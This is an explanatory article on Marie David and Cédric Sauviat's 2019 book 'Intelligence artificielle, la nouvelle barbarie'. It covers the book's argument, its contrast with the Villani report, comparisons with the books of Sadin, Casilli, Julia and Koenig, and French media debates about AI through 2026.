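# "Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie" by Marie David and Cédric Sauviat, and its reception in France in 2019

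## What does the book argue, and how did French media respond?

*Intelligence artificielle, la nouvelle barbarie* ("Artificial intelligence, the new barbarism") is a 2019 French book by two engineers, Marie David and Cédric Sauviat. It argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is not a form of progress like any other, and that society is not obliged to accept it. The book is techno-critical, meaning that it asks whether people should adopt a technology at all, as well as how they should use or regulate it. It came out about three years before ChatGPT, in a country whose government had just made AI a national priority.

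References to the book often credit David alone, but the publisher's description of *La nouvelle barbarie* names both David and Sauviat and presents them as graduates of the École Polytechnique, one of France's most selective engineering schools. David was an insider who had run several teams working on big data and AI in banking and insurance. Sauviat headed a company, had campaigned for several years for a public debate on the consequences of AI, and regularly discussed the subject in the media. The book's objection to AI does not depend on a belief that the technology fails.

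### The argument

The promotional summary sets out the book's case in some detail. It is decent evidence of what the book claims but a poor guide to how well the book argues.

The book starts from AI's growing place in daily life by 2019, through location tracking, automatic email replies and personalised shopping suggestions. Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon (known in France as the GAFA) assured the public that this was for its own good. Sauviat and David dispute this with one argument about what a human being is and another about money and power.

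On the human side, David and Sauviat claim that AI contains a philosophy that promotes an equivalence between people and machines. Accepting this equivalence makes it possible to imagine "une pensée sans sujet", thinking without a subject. For example, a program can produce the same sentence as a judge, but without a judge's point of view, possible doubts or ability to answer for the decision. If the two count as the same act, the judge's inner life is not essential to judging. This is probably what the description means when it accuses AI of denying subjectivity.

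David and Sauviat also argue that AI, by imitating people, challenges and sometimes surpasses them in areas essential to life in society, such as justice, medicine and the organisation of work. They fear that people will become passive, that human relations will suffer badly and that democracy will lose its foundations. How one leads to the next is less clear from the description. A possible reconstruction is that people who hand over their judgement lose the habit of using it, and democracy needs citizens who have that habit.

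The book also makes an economic argument. According to its description, AI brings new services that are sometimes useful and certainly efficient, but it makes societies dangerously unstable, and the profit goes mainly to the GAFA.

A state could go some way towards answering the second of these complaints by taxing the GAFA heavily or building its own AI industry, but neither would address the first. The first is also easier to attack. A radiologist can rely on a program that finds tumours better than she does without believing that the program thinks or that she is a kind of machine. If so, David and Sauviat have blamed the tool for the opinions of some of its promoters. A defender of the book could reply that a hospital or court that treats the person and the program as interchangeable has adopted the equivalence in practice, whatever its staff believe. The dispute then depends largely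 on how much hospitals and courts actually let programs decide.

Sauviat and David also deny that AI is an irrevocable "sens de l'Histoire", a direction in which history is bound to run. Their case for refusing AI depends on this, since readers could agree that AI does all this harm and still see no point in refusing something unavoidable.

The word *barbarie* appears in the title but nowhere else in the description. It most likely refers to the denial of subjectivity and the damage to human relations. The barbarism would then be "new" because it comes from a society's most advanced tools rather than from a lack of civilisation.

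### The official view: the Villani report

The publisher's description sets the book against a "discours dominant" (prevailing discourse) and attributes the reassuring talk about AI to the GAFA and other digital giants. French officials were enthusiastic too. In March 2017, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017) argued for controlled, useful and demystified AI. Claude de Ganay was a deputy from the right-wing party Les Républicains and Dominique Gillot was a Socialist senator. Parliament's office for assessing science and technology adopted their report unanimously.

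The fuller statement came a year later in *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* (Villani, 2018), the report of a six-month mission for the prime minister, Édouard Philippe. Cédric Villani is a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2010 and then entered parliament. The French word *sens* means both "meaning" and "direction"; the official English title is *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. The report describes AI as one of the keys to power in a digital world, and is mostly a plan for France to gain that power. It recommends tripling the number of people trained in AI within three years. It also proposes a network of interdisciplinary AI institutes, with much lighter paperwork and substantial salary supplements to give researchers a reason to turn down offers from the digital giants. Industrial policy, it argues, should concentrate on health, the environment, transport,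 and defence and security.

Much of this became policy. Jean-Noël Barrot, a later minister for digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale that Villani's report had inspired the 2018 national AI strategy, which had a budget of €1.5 billion and led to four such institutes.

On the power of large companies, however, the book and Villani's report are fairly close. Villani complains that a handful of very large players get most of the benefit from data, and warns that France and Europe can already look like "digital colonies". To spread the data more widely, he proposes that the state encourage companies to pool what they hold and, in some cases, be able to compel them to open data of general interest. For David and Sauviat, this could only be half an answer. It might give French hospitals and start-ups a share of the data the GAFA now collect, but it would do so by putting AI into more of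 the places where David and Sauviat do not want it.

Villani and the book also share a worry about work. The book fears that people will become passive, and Villani accepts that working alongside a machine can be alienating as well as liberating. But Villani treats this as a problem of design and labour law. He proposes an index by which companies could measure how well they combine people and machines, along with new legislation on working conditions.

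On justice and other sensitive decisions, the report focuses on the "black box" problem, in which engineers can observe a system's inputs and outputs but often cannot explain what happens in between. Villani wants sworn public experts to have the power to audit algorithms. Developers would also have to assess the risk of discrimination, following the model of the privacy assessments that European data protection law already required for some uses of personal data. These are serious safeguards against biased or opaque programs, but they would not stop a fair and transparent program from taking over a decision that, in the book's view, a person ought to make.

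In a passage on police, banking, insurance, justice and the army, the Villani report asks whether there are areas where human judgement, however fallible, should not give way to a machine. It calls for a real debate in society on the matter and recommends an ethics committee whose duties would include organising public debate. Villani wants a political discussion of the aims of AI and whether they are well founded, alongside a national programme to develop it. Sauviat had also been campaigning for a debate, but he and David want refusal to be one of the possible outcomes.

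The report even gives some support to the book's most philosophical claim. Villani describes AI as a research programme with an ambitious goal, to understand how human cognition works and to reproduce it. This is a clear statement of the equivalence David and Sauviat object to. An AI researcher might answer that reproducing a process does not make the copy a person. That is true, but the report's definition does not include this distinction.

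Both texts also reject the idea that AI's course is inevitable, but they differ most clearly in what they conclude from this. Villani disputes the belief that Silicon Valley has found the only possible path and that Europe can only follow it, and he concludes that Europe should build its own AI. David and Sauviat deny that anyone has to adopt AI at all. Villani is therefore optimistic less about AI itself than about what good policy can make of it, and his report gives whole chapters to ethics, inequality and ecology.

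Neither author appears in the report's list of the several hundred people the mission heard. The list includes employees of Google, Apple and Facebook, but also critics of the digital industry, among them the philosopher Bernard Stiegler and members of the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net.

### Reception in the French media

A limited web search found no reviews of the book or interviews with its authors from 2019, but the search may have missed some. Some coverage is likely if the publisher is right that Sauviat spoke regularly in the media.

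More is known about French press coverage of AI in general. In *Contesting dominant AI narratives on an industry-shaped ground*, Tsimpoukis analysed nearly 14,000 articles about AI published in nine national newspapers between January 2012 and June 2022. Half came from two business dailies, *Les Échos* and *La Tribune*. *Le Figaro* and *Le Monde* each supplied more than 2,000, the Catholic daily *La Croix* about 500 and the communist *L'Humanité* fewer than 300. A book on the denial of subjectivity was not an obvious fit for the business press that published so much of this coverage.

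Tsimpoukis grouped the text of the articles into themes by finding words that tend to occur together, then mapped which people and organisations the articles mentioned together. Coverage rose sharply in 2018, the year of President Emmanuel Macron's AI plan and the Villani report. From 2016 to 2019, government announcements, AI conferences and financial support for start-ups made up about 23% of the material. The international AI economy and the activities of American and Chinese technology giants made up another 18%. Four groups of names dominated the map: big technology companies, French and European politicians, carmakers, and the defence, aerospace and security industries. The only other group was a small one around *L'Humanité*, the trade union CGT, the Communist Party and the national ethics committee.

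This supports part of the book's complaint, since there was a dominant discourse on AI in France and it came mostly from companies and the government. Tsimpoukis also found no distinct theme for the environmental impact of AI or for click work, the small, poorly paid online tasks that help train AI systems. The sociologist Antonio Casilli wrote a book about click work.

The study is much weaker evidence about the book itself. It does not mention David or Sauviat, but its map shows only names that appeared together more than thirty times, so a handful of reviews would not have put them on it. The study also leaves out magazines, radio and online outlets, which might well have given an essay of this kind more coverage than a business daily would. Tsimpoukis acknowledges that the choice of newspapers may miss more critical views of AI.

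French newspapers did publish criticism of AI in these years, mostly when it concerned a particular system. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported on the surveillance platforms that French towns were buying in the name of the "smart city". In 2019 the city of Nice tested facial recognition at its carnival, and *Libération* quoted local opposition councillors who feared what would follow once someone connected the software to databases. Warnings about AI in general could also attract attention, especially when they came from famous people. Coverage surged in 2015 after an open letter on autonomous weapons whose signatories, according to Tsimpoukis, included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. David and Sauviat were two engineers who objected to AI as a whole, with neither a local scandal nor famous names to interest editors.

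After 2020 the newspapers divided along political lines. *L'Humanité*, *Libération*, *Le Monde* and *La Croix* came to write in similar terms about facial recognition, civil liberties and regulation, while *Les Échos*, *Le Figaro* and *La Tribune* wrote more about innovation, the economy and national policy. Even the more critical group mainly discussed which uses of AI the law should restrict, a question much closer to Villani's than to David and Sauviat's.

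## How did it compare with other French books on AI at the time?

Four other French books on AI came out between October 2018 and September 2019, and all four criticized the way companies and governments talked about it. The first was *L'Intelligence artificielle ou l'enjeu du siècle* ("Artificial intelligence, or the challenge of the century"; Sadin, 2018), by the philosopher Éric Sadin. In January 2019 Antonio Casilli published *En attendant les robots* ("Waiting for robots"), on click work. Luc Julia, an engineer who helped create Apple's voice assistant Siri, wrote *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"; Julia and Khayat, 2019) with the novelist Ondine Khayat. In September Gaspard Koenig, a liberal philosopher who founded the think tank GenerationLibre, published *La fin de l'individu* ("The end of the individual"; Koenig, 2019).

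Sadin is the closest of the four to David and Sauviat. Julia is the furthest away, although he starts from a point they share.

### Is AI powerful or oversold?

Julia blames the name "artificial intelligence", which he traces in the English edition, *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence* (Julia and Khayat, 2019), to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College in the United States. The organisers proposed to work from the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. They got nowhere near this, but the name stuck. Julia's favourite evidence is that a program needs about 100,000 pictures to recognise a cat with 95% accuracy, while a child, he says, needs two. He concludes that machines and brains work in quite different ways, and that "AI" should stand for "augmented intelligence". He thinks people who expect robots to take over the world are making the same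 mistake as people who expect AI to solve every problem.

Julia complains that early neural networks led people to believe in "some sort of equivalence" between the technology and intelligence, and David and Sauviat attack nearly the same idea. Julia treats it as a mistake about how the machines work, and thinks that people who correct it can use them calmly. David and Sauviat think that the technology itself promotes the idea, and they accept that machines sometimes surpass people. Their argument could therefore still hold if machines improved, whereas Julia's depends on the machines staying limited. He has kept to it, maintaining in the subtitle of *IA génératives, pas créatives* (Julia, 2025) that AI "still" does not exist. But his claim that these systems invent nothing new is much harder to defend now than it was in 2019.

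Casilli also thinks that the industry oversells AI, because it hides the people who do much of the work. La Vie des idées' *Cannibal Machine*, the English version of a review by Martin Gibert, sets out his argument that automation often displaces work instead of removing it. A cash machine, for example, does part of a bank teller's job and leaves the rest to the customer. AI systems likewise depend on click work, and Casilli counts about a hundred million people worldwide who do it, 260,000 of them in France. Amazon's marketplace for this work is called Mechanical Turk, after an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Julia also tells the story of the Turk, but as a hoax that made people believe in intelligent machines, while Casilli is more interested in the hidden man.

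Sadin takes AI's power much more seriously. He also rejects the name "artificial intelligence", and told Jardinet (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, that the systems are not even a partial replica of human intelligence. But he argues that while earlier digital tools gave people access to information, the new ones tell them what is true and therefore what to do. He calls this a "pouvoir injonctif" (a power to issue instructions). In an article from February 2018, Sadin (2018) distinguished degrees of this power, from encouragement (a digital assistant suggests a diet) to prescription (a system assesses a bank loan) to coercion (a system dictates a worker's movements).

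Koenig is somewhere in between. According to the publisher's summary in the reissue of *La fin de l'individu* (Koenig, 2024), he worries about AI's capacity to predict and manipulate behaviour on a large scale, but doesn't expect it to threaten the human species or take people's jobs.

AI can therefore be powerful whether or not it is intelligent. A bank can use a scoring program to decide who gets a mortgage, even though the program doesn't understand what a house is. Julia's answer to whether AI is intelligent does little to settle whether it is powerful, which is the question that matters to Sadin and to David and Sauviat.

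### What does it threaten?

Sadin thinks AI mainly harms people's ability to judge for themselves. He expects human assessment to become more marginal as automated assessment improves, although promoters of AI describe people and machines as complementary. In his view, programs meant to support decisions end up making them. He thinks this also harms politics, which he understands as making uncertain choices together after conflict and deliberation, because an "automated invisible hand" leaves nothing to deliberate about. He considers the usual debates about privacy and biased data too narrow, since even an unbiased system would still be used to state the truth on people's behalf, mostly for someone's profit.

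This is very close to David and Sauviat's fear of passivity, and it adds that people become passive through many small pieces of good advice, an explanation their publisher's description leaves out.

Koenig tells a similar story from a liberal point of view. In a preview for *Philosophie magazine*, Enjalbert (2019) explains that Koenig regards free will as the basis of individual rights, markets, voting and criminal justice. In his account, people give it up gradually because delegating each choice is comfortable and efficient. He imagines the result as a series of paradoxes, including art without artists, science without causes and justice without culprits.

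Koenig's explanation of the harm is more specific than Sadin's. He told Napreenko in a 2023 interview, *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, that a navigation app may not give a driver the best route for that driver, because it is improving the traffic as a whole. He sees this as utilitarian logic, which accepts a loss to one person when the total improves. Ungern-Sternberg (2021), a legal scholar who admired Koenig's book, asks in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu* whether his real target is utilitarianism, since a dictator could also use AI, and so, with luck, could a free person. The objection seems right, and it is also a problem for Sadin, who says that AI promotes "widespread utilitarianism". It has less force against David and Sauviat, who object to treating a person and a program as equivalent, whatever the program is designed to achieve.

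Casilli writes about people in an active role. He describes three forms of "digital labor": on-demand work such as driving for Uber, paid micro-tasks, and the unpaid activity of social media users, whose clicks produce data that companies can sell. The third is the most contentious. Casilli points out that "click farms" pay people to do exactly what ordinary users do for free. Gibert replies that users get a free service they enjoy in return for their data, and he asks whether the theory would still hold if AI could learn from unlabelled data. Neither objection does much to weaken Casilli's account of paid micro-workers.

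Like Casilli, David and Sauviat complain that the profits go to a few companies. But his evidence complicates their picture of the passive human being, because even if the person who accepts a recommendation may be passive, the people who made it possible work hard for very little pay.

Julia thinks the danger comes from people, who might build killer robots or train a chatbot on racist material. He also worries that exaggerated fears will bring on another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest dry up. He calls an OECD forecast of 8% job losses absurd, and recalls that when robots displaced skilled workers at Renault in the 1960s, the company quickly moved many of them to other posts. Yet he says the real questions about technology concern politics and the distribution of wealth, and asks whether Silicon Valley will get richer while everyone else stagnates. He seems to share this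 concern with David and Sauviat.

### Refuse, regulate or reform?

Julia wants "fair regulation", but not too much of it. He thinks the law should severely punish people who deliberately train systems on racist or sexist sources, and that a chatbot should have to meet strict guidelines before the public can use it. But he doesn't think legislators should tell researchers which data to use. He also denies that deep neural networks are inexplicable, one of Villani's main worries.

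Casilli favours reforms that don't require anyone to give up AI. He wants society to recognise click work as work, and click workers to see themselves as a class. In his conclusion, he explores worker-owned cooperative platforms and a digital basic income.

Koenig's remedy begins with a play on words, replacing *libre arbitre*, the usual French term for free will, with *arbitre libre*, something like "free arbitration". He accepts that outside causes shape people's choices, but says people can still be free if they understand those causes and decide in advance how far to follow them. For example, a reader could choose which books a shop bases its suggestions on. Since this is hard to do alone, Koenig wants people to own their personal data and be able to move it between services.

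This reflects a clear disagreement with David and Sauviat. Koenig told Napreenko that technology is neutral and that societies decide how to use it, while David and Sauviat think that AI contains a philosophy of its own. Koenig dislikes moratoria on AI, but he does not oppose every refusal of technology. He cites human cloning as a technology that societies have rejected by conscious political choice, and he has proposed banning social networks for under-16s.

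Sadin calls for opposition to an "antihumanist" offensive, but in practical terms he told Jardinet that he wanted accounts from the workplaces, schools and hospitals where AI systems operate, and the rejection of "certain devices" that violate people's integrity and dignity. David and Sauviat make a broader case for refusing AI as such.

The closest match for that breadth comes from Pièces et main d'œuvre ("parts and labour"), an anti-industrial group. According to Jarrige, in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, the group used to hold "Luddite cafés" in Grenoble, named after the English workers who broke machines at the start of the industrial era. Its site carries *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle*, an undated essay by an unnamed physicist who teaches in a lycée. The essay refers to the chatbots of 2022, so it was written after David and Sauviat's 2019 book.

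The physicist argues that a debate limited to how to apply AI has already excluded the question "for or against AI?", and with it everyone who is not a technical expert. Even if the misuse of personal data, the environmental damage and the surveillance disappeared, the main dangers would remain, in the physicist's view, because people who hand over their thinking lose the ability to think. Like David and Sauviat, the physicist denies that any "sens de l'histoire" makes AI inevitable. The physicist also dismisses ethics committees and moratoria, since a delay of one year or ten would not solve any of the problems.

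The essay is consistent, but David and Sauviat suspect moderate critics of playing a part alongside the enthusiasts. This leaves little room for someone who wants AI in hospitals but not in courts.

### A program that advises a judge

Suppose a court convicts a man of burglary. A program compares his record, age, job and address with those of past offenders, rates him a high risk and recommends three years in prison. The judge was planning to give him eighteen months and is free to ignore the advice. The case is invented, and what follows applies David and Sauviat's arguments to it rather than reporting what they wrote.

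Julia would see a statistical tool that may have a problem in its data. He notes that the law forbids lenders to consider ethnic origin, but an applicant's address may reveal it, and the burglar's data could reveal it too. For loans, he suggests calculating the smallest change in the applicant's details that would reverse the decision. For the burglar, that change might be a steady job. Once the court knows this and has corrected any bias, the judge can make a better-informed decision.

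Sadin would doubt that the judge is really free to disagree with the program. If she gives eighteen months instead of the recommended three years and the man reoffends, she will have to explain why she ignored the program, but nobody will ask her to explain why she followed it. After a decade of this, she will simply impose the sentence it recommends. Removing the program's bias would not help, and might even leave her with fewer reasons to disagree.

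Koenig would ask where the three years came from. A program designed to reduce crime overall may be right on average and still get this man punished for what people like him tend to do. A court that reasons this way gives little weight to guilt. Koenig could perhaps accept the program if judges had deliberated about what it should take into account and regularly overruled it.

Casilli would ask which workers prepared the thousands of old case files used to train the program, and how much they earned. The judge also supplies data, since each sentence she hands down is an example for the next version. His argument could help the workers get a better deal, but it doesn't settle whether the judge should consult the program at all.

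David and Sauviat's objection to thinking without a subject is clearest when a program replaces the judge. Here a judge still makes the decision and can still have doubts, so the case is harder for them than it first appears. To object to a program that only gives advice, they need something like Sadin's claim that advice turns into decision. The physicist would add that judges who no longer work out sentences will forget how, just as drivers who follow a GPS stop choosing their own route.

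A court could check part of this by tracking how often judges depart from the recommendation. If they do so often, and continue to over the years, that would favor Julia's view over Sadin's. Whatever the result, it wouldn't answer Casilli's question about pay.

### How the press discussed such books

Henne (2017) surveyed new books on AI in *Intelligence artificielle*, an article for *Le Monde des livres*, the literary supplement of *Le Monde*. She began with Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the fear that machines might endanger humanity, then turned to two computer science professors who wanted to separate fact from fiction. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia attacked the "singularity", the supposed moment when AI begins to improve itself and the human era starts to end. He argued that nothing in current research justified predicting a leap to conscious machines. Laurence Devillers described companion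 robots, which had already helped Alzheimer's patients and autistic children, and asked who would be liable for a robot that learns.

Henne was sympathetic to both and critical of the GAFA. She reported Ganascia's charge that these companies were taking over state functions in security and health, and concluded that people should fear whoever decides what the machines are for. This is a sensible way to sort prophets from realists, but David and Sauviat would fit neither group, because they neither predicted a machine uprising nor thought that AI would be acceptable in better hands.

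The books of 2018 and 2019 reached a fairly wide range of outlets. Jardinet wrote that Sadin's book had made headlines in France, then asked him why critical views of AI had so little resonance. Sadin blamed a "bankruptcy of consciousness". Casilli (2019) announced that *Le Monde* was running an extract from his book on the day it came out. In July, Gibert (2019) called Casilli's book dense, well documented and stimulating in *Cannibale machine*, and LDH (2019), the magazine of France's Human Rights League, reviewed it in October. On the public radio network franceinfo, Colombain (2019) presented Julia as a Siri inventor who contradicted the marketing talk about AI. Julia was by then a vice-president at Samsung, which itself marketed AI, and his position probably helped him get coverage.

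Koenig interviewed more than 120 people from San Francisco to Beijing for his book, which the news magazine *Le Point* co-published. *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, a newspaper for doctors, found him "un brin agaçant" (a touch annoying) for calling himself a philosopher, and envied his address book. But its reviewer agreed that the urgent task was to protect a right to wander and to dissent, and described the spread of data-driven decisions as an "invasion barbare" (barbarian invasion), language similar to the "barbarie" in David and Sauviat's title.

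### After ChatGPT

Sadin returned to the subject with *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* (Sadin, 2025), "The desert of ourselves". His earlier book was about systems that tell people what to do, and this one is about systems that write, draw and compose for them. It ends with seven demands and seven types of action. In an interview with Libération (2025), Sadin called the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 a complete paradigm shift and said that pupils were giving up writing, an activity that helps to form thought. He also said that people had two or three years left to make themselves heard. He had organised a counter-summit the previous winter, while France was hosting a world summit on AI.

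Sébastien Navarro is sympathetic to Sadin but not convinced. In *L'IA et les chimpanzés du futur*, a review published in À contretemps in January 2026, he suspects that Sadin no longer really believes in his own remedies. He also accuses Sadin of sometimes idealising the past, pointing out that the old schoolroom also taught children obedience and patriotism. Navarro adds that in 2018 Sadin did not yet regard AI as an anthropological break. This is doubtful, as Sadin used almost exactly those words to Jardinet in February 2019.

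By 2025 organisations were also criticising AI. *L'IA contre les droits humains, sociaux et environnementaux*, the founding manifesto of the coalition Hiatus, published in early 2025, demands democratic control of AI and a "drastic limitation" of its uses. Readers of the 2019 books would have recognised many of its complaints, including the exploitation of workers in the global South, the concentration of power, and the unknown human consequences of delegating health care and education to machines. The signatories include the presidents of the Human Rights League, a judges' union and a lawyers' union. Hiatus rejects the idea that the spread of AI is inevitable, but accepts that some specific applications may serve the general interest. This makes it more cautious than David and Sauviat, but much more radical than Villani.

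Critics of AI still disagree about whether to refuse it. A collective volume by Alombert, Bates and colleagues (2026) is advertised as a path between "blind fascination" and "irrational rejection". Jarrige (November 2025) describes a debate between those who would welcome AI and those who would resist it. He reports that the sociologist Juan Sebastián Carbonell has called for a Luddite revival, and that Franck Cochoy, also a sociologist, has argued that criticism of AI can be a kind of prejudice in favour of humans. Bonanni (2025) replied to Cochoy's article in *Les êtres humains sont-ils des machines comme les autres ?* ("Are human beings machines like any others?"), a question David and Sauviat had argued about six years earlier.
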